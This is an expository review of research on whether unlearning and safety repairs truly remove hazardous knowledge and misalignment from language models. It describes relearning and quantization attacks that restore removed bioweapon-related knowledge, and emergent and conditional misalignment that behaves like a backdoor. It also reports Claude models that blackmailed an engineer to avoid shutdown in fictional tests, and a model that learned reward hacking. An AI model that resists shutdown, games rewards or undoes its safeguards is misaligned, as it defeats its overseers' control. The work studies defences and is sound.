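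The missing words returned more than 70% of the time when unlearning had been light, and less often when it had gone further. In the TOFU test, success fell after about 40 steps of retraining, perhaps because the model began to overfit the few examples it was given.

Hu, Fu and colleagues also retrained models on general information from public articles related to WMDP questions. Another language model then rated their answers higher for relevance and quality than before, but a fluent answer could get a high rating without containing the forgotten knowledge.

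Multiple-choice accuracy is a better measure of that. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) used it on the WMDP biology questions to compare two unlearning methods with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trained the model to refuse. The original model, Zephyr-7B, scored 64.4%. The table shows accuracy after each repair, after further training on ten examples about general biology, and after removing the directions that the repair had introduced, without any training.

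| Repair | After repair | After ten biology examples | After removing directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 29.9% | 61.6% | 64.7% |
| NPO | 29.5% | 52.7% | 45.1% |
| DPO (refusal training) | 27.9% | 57.0% | 50.7% |

Ten questions on general biology cannot teach a model the answers to hundreds of questions about dangerous pathogens. The ten questions were multiple-choice, but the RMU model did not need to relearn that format, since it still scored 57.1% on MMLU, one point below the original model.

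Łucki and colleagues interpret NPO's smaller recovery as a sign of deeper unlearning. However, NPO also damaged the model more, cutting MMLU accuracy to 52.1%, and that damage alone may slow recovery. With 1,000 general biology examples, all three models recovered fully.

The ten examples, which the paper describes as unrelated to the forgotten knowledge, contain unrelated facts but are on a related subject. A later experiment suggests that the subject makes a difference. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built variants of RMU that either move the model's internal state on forget-set text along a meaningful direction, such as one for truthfulness, or remove the part of the state along that direction. They then retrained the unlearned models on 5 to 1,000 samples from one of three sources. A small number of samples from the forget set, or from general texts in the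 same field, restored the knowledge, but ordinary Wikipedia articles did not.

The two results are compatible. Retraining on general biology restored the knowledge in both studies, and the examples that failed to restore it were about other subjects. The studies also used different unlearned models, and Łucki and colleagues retrained on multiple-choice questions, while Dang and colleagues used running text.

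The unlearning objective suggests why retraining on Wikipedia failed. Dang and colleagues had used Wikipedia text as the retain set, so unlearning kept the model's internal state normal on such text. Training on an article that doesn't activate the block would do little to change it. General biology text is close enough to the forgotten topic to activate the block at least partly.

Dang and colleagues also report a recovery that is hard to explain as reteaching. In the variant that used a random direction, unlearning cut accuracy on the biology questions from 63.9% to 26.8%, and retraining on five cybersecurity samples from the forget set raised it to 58.1%. Texts about cybersecurity contain no answers about pathogens, so the model must have kept its biology knowledge, and unlearning must have blocked access to both subjects together.

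### Why recovery is quick

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation based on which parts of the model's internal state change during unlearning. They recorded MLP activations in Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and computed the principal components, which are directions $v_1, v_2, \dots$ ordered by how much the activations vary along them. A few dominant components accounted for most of the variation, and many minor ones accounted for the rest.

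Let $h_o$, $h_u$ and $h_r$ be an activation in the original model, after unlearning and after retraining. The share of the change along $v_k$ that retraining reverses is

$$\frac{(h_u - h_r)\cdot v_k}{(h_u - h_o)\cdot v_k},$$

which is 1 for a full reversal and 0 for none. Unlearning by gradient ascent mostly changed the dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. It reversed much less of the change along the minor components.

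To explain the difference, Xiao and colleagues approximate the model as linear in its weights, which is reasonable for small changes. After $n$ steps of retraining, the reversed share is then about

$$1 - e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2 n},$$

where $\sigma_k^2$ is the variance along $v_k$ and $c$ is a constant. Suppose $c\,\sigma_k^2$ is 0.5 for a dominant component and 0.005 for a minor one. After ten steps, retraining has reversed 99% of the change along the dominant component and 5% along the minor one.

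Dominant components reflect what many texts have in common, so training on almost any related example moves them back toward their original state. This fits the finding that a few samples on one topic can restore knowledge of another. The shared content also explains why unlearning tends to change these components, since that is the quickest way to affect the whole forget set.

Their remedy, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), removes the average activation's direction and the largest principal components from each activation before computing the unlearning loss, so the loss rewards changes along the remaining components. They added MCU to RMU and to MLP Breaking, which trains MLP outputs to be at right angles to their original values. They also combined it with CIR (Collapse of Irrelevant Representations), an earlier technique that removes dominant components from the weight updates. The table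 shows percent accuracy before and after retraining in Deeb and Roger's split-set test.

| Method | WMDP cybersecurity | WMDP biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | 64.0 | 68.4 |
| RMU | 28.7 → 54.6 | 26.7 → 49.8 | 33.0 → 64.3 |
| RMU + MCU | 28.8 → 53.9 | 28.0 → 48.7 | 30.8 → 54.9 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 → 55.8 | 29.9 → 58.8 | 27.0 → 51.5 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 → 37.2 | 22.1 → 29.7 | 32.7 → 39.4 |
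| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 → 31.6 | 22.8 → 26.4 | 25.9 → 30.9 |

MCU alone made little difference to RMU on the two WMDP sets. Most of the improvement to MLP Breaking came from CIR, with a smaller gain from MCU. With both CIR and MCU, accuracy after retraining was within seven points of guessing on every set, and MMLU accuracy stayed within about a point of the original model's 65.1%.

Xiao and colleagues emphasize the gap between accuracy before and after retraining, but this gap overstates how much MCU helped on the cybersecurity questions. MCU narrowed it from 17.0 points to 5.7, and about half of that reduction came from lower accuracy after retraining. The other half came from higher accuracy before retraining. Without MCU, accuracy before retraining was 20.2%, below the 25% expected from guessing, so even a model with no knowledge left might have gained a few points from retraining.

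A further comparison supports their explanation. On the cybersecurity questions, subtracting the 32 dominant directions left 31.6% accuracy after retraining. Subtracting 32 middle-ranked directions left 36.9%, and subtracting 32 random ones left 37.6%, both about the same as without MCU. But the results are sensitive to details. On biology, leaving out the average direction raised accuracy after retraining to 35.4%, which is worse than not using MCU.

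It is less clear whether MCU removes the knowledge. The method puts the change where retraining is slow to reverse it, which could make the knowledge harder to recover without deleting it. The formula implies that minor components recover eventually, though Xiao and colleagues argue separately that retraining examples produce conflicting updates along these components, which largely cancel out.

A model can resist relearning without having lost the knowledge, as Dang and colleagues found with one of their models. After unlearning with the truthfulness direction, it scored 29.7% on the biology questions, and after retraining on five forget-set samples it scored 25.3%. Yet when they removed the directions along which unlearning had shifted its activations, it scored 62.8%, close to the original 63.9%. Retraining also cut its MMLU accuracy from 54.9% to 47.4%, so general damage may have prevented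 recovery.

### A high score before retraining

Standard unlearning scores don't predict how a model will do after retraining. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) introduces a method of the same name that alternates between repairing performance on the retain set and making the model's predictions on the forget set more uncertain. The method stops raising uncertainty on a token once it reaches 70% of the maximum. On Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, it had the best overall score for all three sizes of TOFU forget set and best resisted two standard prompts meant to bring out forgotten answers.

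Toufikuzzaman and colleagues then fine-tuned the unlearned models for one pass over the forget set. Both BLADE and its closest competitor, PDU, performed worse afterward. The researchers suggest that BLADE changes the model just enough to hide the forgotten text at the level of individual tokens, with no safety margin.

This test used a single random seed, and it retrained the models on the same facts they were supposed to have forgotten. Even a model that had never seen those facts would have learned some of them. The result therefore shows that BLADE loses its good scores after retraining, but not how much knowledge BLADE had left in place. Giving TOFU's reference model the same retraining would help to settle that.

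The results before retraining also show a problem with the overall score, which rewards a model for making answers less likely than they would be if it had never learned them. With 1% of the authors to forget, BLADE scored 0.808, while a model that had never seen those authors scored only 0.655. That model gave the correct answers an average probability of 0.166, because some are easy to guess. With BLADE, the average was 0.002. Optimizing this score trains a model to avoid certain answers, which is closer to suppression than to removal.

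BLADE also leaves the original weights frozen and puts all its changes in LoRA matrices. Switching these matrices off restores the original model, which Toufikuzzaman and colleagues count as an advantage. But anyone who has the files can undo the repair without retraining, unless the developer merges the matrices into the weights and releases only the merged model.

### Recovery through rounding

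Quantization can also bring back forgotten knowledge, depending on the precision. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (October 2024), unlearned models tended to recover this knowledge at 4 bits per weight, but at 8 bits they behaved much like the full-precision versions.

The difference comes from how far apart the available values are. In the earlier example, neighboring 4-bit values are 0.1 apart. Over the same range, 8-bit values are about 0.006 apart, so most of a shift from 0.31 to 0.34 survives.

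Rounding also harms the model, which makes recovery harder to measure. Before any unlearning, rounding the original model's weights to 4 bits cut its score for word-for-word recall of a set of news articles from 58.4 to 34.2. Testers should therefore compare a rounded unlearned model with a rounded original, because a comparison with the full-precision original would make the recovery look smaller than it is.

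Newer methods that resist retraining may still be vulnerable to rounding of the model's weights. Xiao and colleagues list rounding among the threats they have not yet tested MCU against. Combining MCU with CIR barely affects the model's performance on ordinary text, which suggests it may change many weights only slightly. Rounding is most likely to erase such small changes.

### Retraining a model is not the same as prompting it

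Quick recovery is evidence that knowledge survived in the weights, but it doesn't prove that a user could reach that knowledge by prompting, because retraining changes the weights and a prompt doesn't. In the random-direction model of Dang and colleagues, retraining on five biology samples from the forget set raised accuracy on the biology questions from 26.8% to 59.0%, while a text prefix optimized to defeat the unlearning raised it only to 30.1%. The two kinds of attack sometimes have similar effects, though. When Łucki and colleagues used a similar prefix on the RMU model, accuracy rose from 29.9% to 53.9%.

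Keeping the weights private doesn't rule out retraining either. Hu, Fu and colleagues point out that some companies let customers fine-tune a model through an online service, which may be enough for a relearning attack. Customers could also undo unlearning by accident. Ten questions about general biology restored most of the hazardous knowledge in the RMU model, and a company building a biology tutor might train on thousands of them. A developer who offers fine-tuning therefore needs to repeat the safety tests on each customer's fine-tuned model.

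## Can a repaired model still misbehave outside the tests?

Most users can't retrain a model, but they can send it prompts that the developer never tried. When the fault is as broad as emergent misalignment, an untested prompt on any topic may trigger it.

Betley and colleagues first described emergent misalignment in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The users had not asked for insecure code, and the answers did not warn them about it. The model then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code. Models trained on secure answers to the same requests did not.

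On open-ended questions such as "How do I make a quick buck?", the insecure-code model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time. When the researchers changed the prompts to suggest a coding context, the rate rose to 65%. A developer who repaired this model would probably test it on the plain questions. Even if the rate on those fell to almost zero, the developer wouldn't know how often the model still gave misaligned answers to the prompts that suggest a coding context.

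### How a few good examples can repair a broad fault

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) give good reason to expect a small repair to spread. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they traced the misbehavior to something GPT-4o had learned before the bad fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, chosen from 2.1 million. They measured which features became more active after fine-tuning on insecure code or bad advice. Then they added the leading candidates to the original model's activations, one at a time, to see which made it misbehave.

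The feature with the strongest effect responds to quotes from morally questionable characters and to prompts that tell a model to play a character without rules. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Several other influential features respond to sarcasm.

"Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment" suggests that a model learns to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining. Bad advice is easier to predict if its author is malicious, so training on it would strengthen a malicious character and make the model behave badly on other subjects too. In an experiment that directly supports this, adding the toxic persona feature to the original model, without any fine-tuning, improved its predictions on every bad-advice dataset and worsened them on almost all the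 good-advice ones.

The pattern also appears in models other than GPT-4o. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues studied four open-weight models. Steering single features produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in healthy models and brought misaligned models back to near their original rates.

If a few shared features cause most of the misbehavior, a repair that weakens them on one subject should help on others. Wang and colleagues tested this on the insecure-code model. Fine-tuning it on fewer than 150 examples of secure code reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, which was a single ambiguous answer. Fine-tuning it on a similar number of correct health answers reduced the score to 0.5%. The test questions covered politics, power, money and dangerous activities as well as health, so the health repair carried over to subjects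 outside its training examples.

### Prevention that leaves a cue behind

In *Conditional misalignment* (April 2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues changed the test questions to resemble the bad training data and studied three interventions: diluting the bad data with good data, fine-tuning on good data afterwards, and *inoculation prompting*, which adds an instruction to the training examples that makes the bad behavior seem acceptable or expected. Only the later fine-tuning repairs a model that already has the fault, since dilution and inoculation are meant to prevent it.

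To test dilution, they trained models on insecure code mixed with ordinary chat in varying proportions, then asked each model eight standard questions, 100 times each. They repeated the questions with a system prompt instructing the model to fill in a template and return its answer as a Python string. The requested format is harmless but resembles the coding data. A separate experiment used insecure code that users had explicitly requested for teaching, which Betley and colleagues had found harmless, with a similar classroom framing as the cue. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers.

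| Training data | Model | Without cue | With cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% chat | GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% insecure code, 10% chat | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 43.3% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.3% |
| Insecure code requested for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |

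Adding even a little ordinary chat to the training mix almost eliminated misaligned answers to questions without the cue. With the cue, GPT-4o's misalignment barely changed when the share of insecure code fell from 90% to 20%. Some misalignment remained under the cue even at 5%.

The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, models were trained on recipes that contained poison if and only if the dish contained fish or seafood. GPT-4o, trained on a mix with 20% poisoned recipes, gave no misaligned answers to the plain questions. But it gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, though neither question was about cooking. The separation was weaker in GPT-4.1, which gave some misaligned answers to plain questions even with 10% poisoned recipes.

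Inoculation prompting left cues for misbehavior that are harder to guess. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code under a system prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant. The trained model gave misaligned answers under harmless system prompts too, including one that described it as a truth-seeking AI. The original model and a model trained on secure code did not.

They also inoculated models against a dataset that leads GPT-4.1 to identify as Hitler when a question asks for answers in a particular format. The inoculation prompt told the model to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. Without a system prompt, the inoculated models almost never called themselves Hitler, while models without inoculation did so 31% of the time. With the inoculation prompt, the inoculated models did so close to 100% of the time. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters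 also brought the persona back in some models. However, results varied widely between training runs, and after inoculation with a differently worded prompt, a much narrower range of prompts brought the persona back.

Misaligned answers were less common when the training data resembled the model's own output. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, using an inoculation prompt that asked for them. Under that prompt, the trained model gave misaligned answers to the standard questions 21.6% of the time if another model had written the training answers, and 11.6% if GPT-4.1 had written them itself. For the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.1, the rate was 3.1% after training on full reasoning traces, compared with 18.4% in an earlier run without reasoning.

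### Does later fine-tuning leave the same remainder?

To test repair, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful and harmless chat. After all 10,000 examples, the misalignment rate was near zero on the plain questions but 0.41% with the coding prompt, about ten times as high. The original GPT-4o scored 0%.

With eight questions, 100 answers to each and three training runs, 0.41% is only about ten answers out of 2,400, and a tenth of that is one answer. But the same pattern appeared in GPT-4.1, with a second source of chat data, and in DeepSeek-V3.1 even after about 43,000 examples. Other coding cues also raised the rate, including a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. The remaining misbehavior is therefore probably real, but it is far rarer than after dilution.

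Dubiński and colleagues suggest that all their results have the same explanation: fine-tuning on bad data has an *unconditional* component, which shifts the model's behavior in general, and a *conditional* component, which ties bad behavior to features of the training data such as code templates. The interventions reduce the unconditional component but don't fully erase the conditional one. Only a narrow set of cues triggers the conditional component, but once a cue is present, the model misbehaves on many subjects, much like a model with an unintended backdoor.

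Dilution fits this account well, but it may not be needed to explain the results of the later fine-tuning. As a rough calculation, suppose a repair divides the odds of a misaligned answer, $p/(1-p)$, by the same factor on every prompt. The rates before the repair were 20% and 65%, or odds of 0.25 and 1.86. To bring the higher rate down to 0.41%, the factor must be about 450. Dividing 0.25 by 450 gives a rate of about 0.06%, or one or two answers in 2,400, which is close to what the researchers observed.

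A repair that weakened the misbehavior equally everywhere would therefore have given similar results, with more misbehavior left under the cue because there was more to begin with. In the model with 90% insecure code, by contrast, dilution lowered the odds of misbehavior only about 6-fold with a cue but more than 60-fold without one, relative to the original insecure-code model. The comparison is rough because the 65% comes from earlier experiments with a different coding cue.

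More misbehavior remained after repair in a study at Anthropic by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), which Dubiński and colleagues summarize. The model had learned *reward hacking* (cheating to get high scores in training) and had become misaligned more broadly. Safety training on chat-like prompts then removed the misalignment on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests where the model acted as an agent, carrying out tasks with tools.

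The difference may lie in what the repair data covered. Dubiński and colleagues tested their repaired models on questions a user might ask in chat, changing only the framing. An agent's tasks differ from chat in much more than framing. These results don't establish that the unconditional and conditional components rely on separate mechanisms inside the model. Dubiński and colleagues did not examine the internals of their own models, though they cite work by Soligo and colleagues (2026) that found distinct directions for broad and narrow misalignment.

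### Would OpenAI's tests have found the remainder?

A model that misbehaved only when a question came in a code template could have shown 0% misbehavior on Wang and colleagues' main test. None of the test's 44 prompts belongs to a coding category, and the published examples are plain questions.

Their other measurements suggest that some of the misbehavior remained. They tested the models on a wider set of 179 prompts covering more kinds of misbehavior. All the scores improved during the repair, but some had not returned to normal after 180 training steps, about five times as many as the main score took to recover. At the end, the model repaired with health advice was more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. The toxic persona feature became less active in the model repaired with health advice but stayed above its original level.

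From this, Wang and colleagues suggest that training on the subject that caused the fault may reverse the original fine-tuning, while training on another subject mainly suppresses the fault's spread. The chat data used by Dubiński and colleagues was on another subject, since the fault came from code. The two papers therefore conflict less than they appear to. Both found that unrelated good examples almost eliminate misaligned answers to plain questions, and that some misbehavior remains on prompts similar to the original data.

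Neither study tested a model repaired with secure code on ordinary questions placed in a code template. That repair is the most likely to affect the conditional component, because its examples contain the same cues as the bad data. A developer can use it only after finding out which data caused the fault.

The feature measurements may also help when a developer doesn't know which cue triggers the misbehavior. When 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, the toxic persona feature was noticeably more active, although the misalignment score was still 0%. Dubiński and colleagues later found conditional misalignment in models trained on a mix with the same share of insecure code. The experiments were separate, so they don't prove that the feature was detecting the hidden misbehavior, but higher activity in the feature is a reason not to trust a misalignment score of 0%.

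### Repairs that reached separate audits

Anthropic faced a similar problem with its Claude 4 generation of models. In tests built around fictional dilemmas, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes several attempts to correct this, mostly in experiments on Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5.

Researchers first tried the most direct repair. They had Claude write many scenarios similar to the tests, in which an AI has a strong goal and an unethical way to reach it. They then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model didn't take the unethical option. Across three tests (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime), the misalignment rate fell only from 22% to 15%.

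The reasoning in the training answers mattered more than the choice they made. When the researchers generated the answers under instructions that encouraged the model to weigh its ethical obligations, the rate of misalignment on the test fell to about 3%, and to about 1% with nearly three times as much of this data. But training on scenarios close to the test did not reduce misalignment on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without reducing it much.

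Training also worked with a quite different dataset, in which the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. After training on 3 million tokens of these conversations, the model did as well on the tests as it did with about 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios. It also did best in the overall misbehavior category of an older version of Anthropic's automated audit.

To produce the advice, the researchers had Claude draft an answer and then rewrite it to fit the relevant part of Claude's *constitution*, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When they skipped the rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19%, so talking about ethical dilemmas was not enough without good advice.

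Kutasov and colleagues used documents instead of conversations. They took a base model, which had completed only pretraining, and trained it on texts about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well. They then gave it ordinary chat training. With a large, well-constructed set of documents, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not specifically about blackmail. This method is closer to retraining a model than to repairing a finished one, because it starts from an earlier version and repeats the later training.

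The improvement from the documents survived a further round of reinforcement learning, but that round used environments aimed at harmlessness, so it was unlikely to undo the improvement. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports weaker effects from a similar approach. Training on documents about misaligned AIs made a model worse on tests close to those documents, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. On more realistic chat and agent tests, it made little difference whether the documents portrayed aligned or misaligned AIs. OpenAI describes these as early negative results, and its documents and later training differed from Anthropic's. Developers can't assume that documents about good behavior will have broad effects, though they can.

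Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios similar to the test. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods. The two models differ in other ways too, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the repair data.

Lindsey wrote in Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgment from someone who works with the models, not a measurement, but it agrees with the results for training close to the test. The advice data shows that training on a narrow dataset can sometimes generalize better.

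### Patch the model or go back?

A developer who finds a fault after several stages of training can patch the finished model, or return to a *checkpoint*, a copy of the weights saved at an earlier stage, and repeat the later training without whatever caused the fault. None of these studies compares the two options directly, so the choice depends on what the studies imply about the causes of such faults.

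Before choosing a remedy, Kutasov and colleagues considered whether their training had accidentally rewarded blackmail, whether blackmail was a side effect of training for other skills, or whether safety training had not covered such situations. They concluded that the gap in coverage was largely responsible. Almost all of the safety data had consisted of chat without tools, and in unfamiliar situations the model seemed to fall back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in stories. In one test, Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, so its good behavior depended partly on the character that safety training had taught it.

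Fixing that fault required new training data, whether the developer added it to the finished model or to an earlier version. Returning to an earlier checkpoint alone would not have fixed it, because the earlier checkpoints had been trained on the same stories and had even less safety training.

The case for returning to an earlier checkpoint is much stronger when the fault comes from an identifiable batch of bad data. Retraining from a checkpoint that predates the batch, with the batch left out, produces something close to a model that never had the fault. Developers then don't have to guess which cues a patch has missed, at least for that batch.

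The developer has to remove nearly all of the bad data. In the dilution experiments, 5% bad data was enough to leave misalignment that appeared only with a cue, so retraining on the same batch with more good examples added could produce a model that passes the standard tests and still has the fault. Fine-tuning on good data afterwards might work better than diluting the bad data. Under the coding prompt, GPT-4o had a misalignment rate of 22.3% when insecure code made up 20% of a mix, compared with 0.41% when the good data came last.

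Retraining also takes time and computing power, and a new run may introduce new faults. For a narrow fault with a known trigger, a patch is often reasonable. Kutasov and colleagues think that direct training makes sense for problems such as susceptibility to a specific jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards). If the developer can generate many variants of that jailbreak and keep some out of training for testing, the repair data and the test can both cover most of the relevant cases.

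Those tests determine what the developer can claim after a patch. A low failure rate on new prompts of the same kind justifies a claim about that kind of prompt. If the developer also tests prompts that resemble the bad data in both format and subject, the claim can include those contexts. Improvement on audits that weren't used to choose or build the repair supports a broader claim, although the model may behave better because it recognizes an audit. None of these results justifies saying that the disposition is gone.

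The number of answers also limits what a test can show. If a repaired model gives no misaligned answers in 800 attempts, 100 for each of the eight standard questions, its true rate of misaligned answers could still be as high as about 0.4%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Dubiński and colleagues found roughly that rate under the coding prompt after 10,000 good examples, so a developer running this test could miss the remaining misalignment even with the right cue in the prompt.

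## Which methods come closer to removal?

Retraining a misaligned model on good answers gives it practice at starting well, but little practice at recovering once an answer has begun to go wrong. He et al. suspect that this is why further training so easily brings a fault back. They designed a repair method called PEARL (Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning) to address this lack of practice.

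### Practicing recovery from a bad start

In the first step of PEARL, He and colleagues sampled 50 answers from the faulty model for each repair prompt and kept the ones that showed the fault. For the hint-follower, these were answers that ended on the planted option, and for the insecure-code model, answers that a judge model scored as misaligned.

Reinforcement learning then starts from three points per prompt. One is the prompt alone. The other two are the prompt followed by the opening of a saved bad answer, cut off at a random depth of up to 256 tokens for the hint-follower and 40 for the insecure-code model. From each starting point, the model being repaired writes several continuations, and only the new text earns a reward. If continuation $i$ earns reward $r_i$, training makes it more or less likely in proportion to

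$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards from the same starting point. Suppose all four continuations of a plain prompt earn +1. There is no difference to learn from, so the method discards the group. If only one of four continuations recovers from a bad start, the rewards are +1, −1, −1 and −1, and the successful one gets a weight of about 1.7. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts only from plain prompts, runs out of such contrasts once the model mostly behaves.

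The table shows how often hints flipped GPT-OSS-20B's answers. The rate before repair was 70.3%. The last column shows a test for accidental damage, in which the researchers trained the repaired models on 6,000 math and coding solutions unrelated to hints.

| Repair | After repair | After 500 bad examples | After 2,000 bad examples | After 6,000 unrelated examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 5.9% | 7.5% | 35.5% | 11.1% |
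| Supervised fine-tuning from bad starts | 8.4% | 9.5% | 35.4% | not reported |
| Reinforcement learning from plain prompts | 6.6% | 9.4% | 36.3% | 12.4% |
| PEARL | 2.0% | 5.8% | 21.8% | 4.1% |

The second row is a useful control because it uses the same bad openings as PEARL but trains the model to copy a fixed correction. Its effect lasted no longer than that of plain supervised training. On this task, the model therefore has to find its own corrections as well as be exposed to bad openings.

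The advantage was larger for the insecure-code model, whose reinforcement-learning repairs began with a short round of supervised training. The main test used eight questions, and a test in the paper's appendix used 48 others that had not been used to create the fault, repair it or compute rewards. The table gives the share of misaligned answers before and after retraining on 18,000 examples of insecure code.

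| Model | 8 questions, before | 8 questions, after | 48 questions, before | 48 questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, never misaligned | 1.45% | 26.52% | not reported | not reported |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 3.83% | 14.82% | 4.7% | 10.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning from bad starts | 1.56% | 12.54% | 1.2% | 12.5% |
| Reinforcement learning from plain prompts | 3.15% | 6.28% | 3.1% | 5.9% |
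| PEARL | 1.02% | 1.67% | 1.6% | 2.0% |

PEARL samples up to three times as many answers as ordinary reinforcement learning, which might explain its lead. He and colleagues checked this by giving both methods 24 answers per prompt. After 18,000 examples, the misalignment rate was 1.50% with ordinary reinforcement learning and 0.12% with PEARL, or about 12 answers in 800 compared with 1. They also had three other models judge the answers, since the judge in the main test had supplied the rewards during training. PEARL's rate stayed below 1.5% with all three.

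In the first row of the table, the PEARL model passes the relearning test, but this may not mean that the repair removed the bad behavior. A repair that restored the original model exactly would leave it as easy to corrupt as the original, which reached 26.5%, yet the PEARL model stayed below 2%. Only added resistance can explain that gap, and whatever the bad fine-tuning left in the weights could still be there. Giving PEARL training to the original model and retraining both would help separate removal from added resistance. For hint-following, the repaired model can't be compared with the original because He and colleagues don't report how the original responds to the same 2,000 bad examples.

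Supervised fine-tuning was sometimes a more durable repair than PEARL. On Qwen3-4B, PEARL cut hint-following to 1.6%, compared with 3.9% for supervised fine-tuning, but both were at about 7.5% after 500 bad examples, and the supervised repair held up much better after 2,000. He et al. attribute this to training data that targets the hint directly. But GPT-OSS-20B received the same kind of data and showed the opposite order, so the explanation is incomplete.

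The strength of the retraining also matters. When the hint-followers were retrained at five times the usual learning rate, PEARL no longer had a clear lead after 2,000 examples. *DETER* (2026), a paper on making models resist fine-tuning, cites earlier work in which stronger fine-tuning settings substantially reduced the durability that other researchers had reported. PEARL's figures should therefore be read as results for the particular attacks tested.

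These experiments also tested whether a repair lasts more than whether it carries over to untested triggers and paraphrases. They included no new kinds of hint, and He and colleagues report no tests with the coding templates that exposed conditional misalignment. When the fault is a backdoor with a known trigger, a direct edit such as NEEDLE takes much less compute than PEARL, but it has not been tested against relearning.

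### Editing where the model looks a fact up

For facts, a repair may last longer if it changes the right part of the model. Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanistic Unlearning*, divide the recall of a fact into two steps. When the model reads an athlete's name, for example, early MLP layers look up the athlete's sport and add it to the residual stream. Later attention heads and MLPs then carry the sport to the end of the prompt and turn it into the next word.

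A sentence that ends "plays the sport of" calls for the word "basketball", while a multiple-choice question calls for a letter. If a repair breaks only the extraction step that writes the word, the sport is still in the residual stream, and the step that picks the letter can use it. If the repair stops the model from looking up the sport, neither step receives it. Many athletes share the extraction step, so retraining on a few of them could restore it for all, whereas a changed lookup might have to be relearned name by name.

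To find the lookup layers, Guo and colleagues trained linear classifiers to predict an athlete's sport from the activations after each layer. Accuracy rose sharply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B, and between layers 2 and 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They then fine-tuned only the MLPs in those layers. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same number of weights chosen by causal tracing, which were often in later layers.

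One task was to remove the models' knowledge of which athletes play basketball while keeping their knowledge of which sports other athletes play. The table shows how often the models still gave the right sport and their general knowledge scores.

| Weights trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% | 61.3% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% | 61.1% |
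| Chosen by attribution patching | 0.0% | 76.7% | 60.2% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% | 60.6% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% | 59.5% |

Attribution patching shows the clearest contrast, because it succeeded completely on the original prompt but failed on most multiple-choice questions. But training the whole model worked nearly as well as training the lookup layers, while lowering the MMLU score by 1.8 points. The questions had four options, so random guessing would score about 25%. Scores of 11.0% and 19.6% are below that, which suggests that the models were avoiding the answer "basketball". Doing so would not hurt their accuracy on the retained athletes, because all the forgotten athletes played basketball and none of the retained ones did.

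A second task doesn't have this flaw. Guo and colleagues assigned a wrong sport to 16 or 64 athletes drawn from all three sports in the data. Only edits to the lookup layers carried over meaningfully to multiple choice, beating every other choice of weights by more than 40 percentage points. The team then followed Deeb and Roger in retraining the models on the true sports of half the athletes and testing them on the other half. This recovered about 20% of the forgotten information after lookup edits and up to 63% after edits guided by causal tracing. However, editing the whole model, all the MLPs or randomly chosen components gave results close to those of the lookup edits, so the retraining test is better evidence against causal tracing than for the lookup layers.

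On CounterFact, retraining recovered at most 7% with any choice of weights, so the results didn't show which choice was better. The lookup edits again did best on the multiple-choice test, where the choices produced different results.

Guo and colleagues also applied their classifiers to the edited models. After edits guided by causal tracing, the classifiers could still identify the athlete's true sport almost perfectly from the early layers. This is partly because the edits were in later layers, and changing a later layer can't alter the activations before it. But the model could still use the information in those activations to answer a different kind of question.

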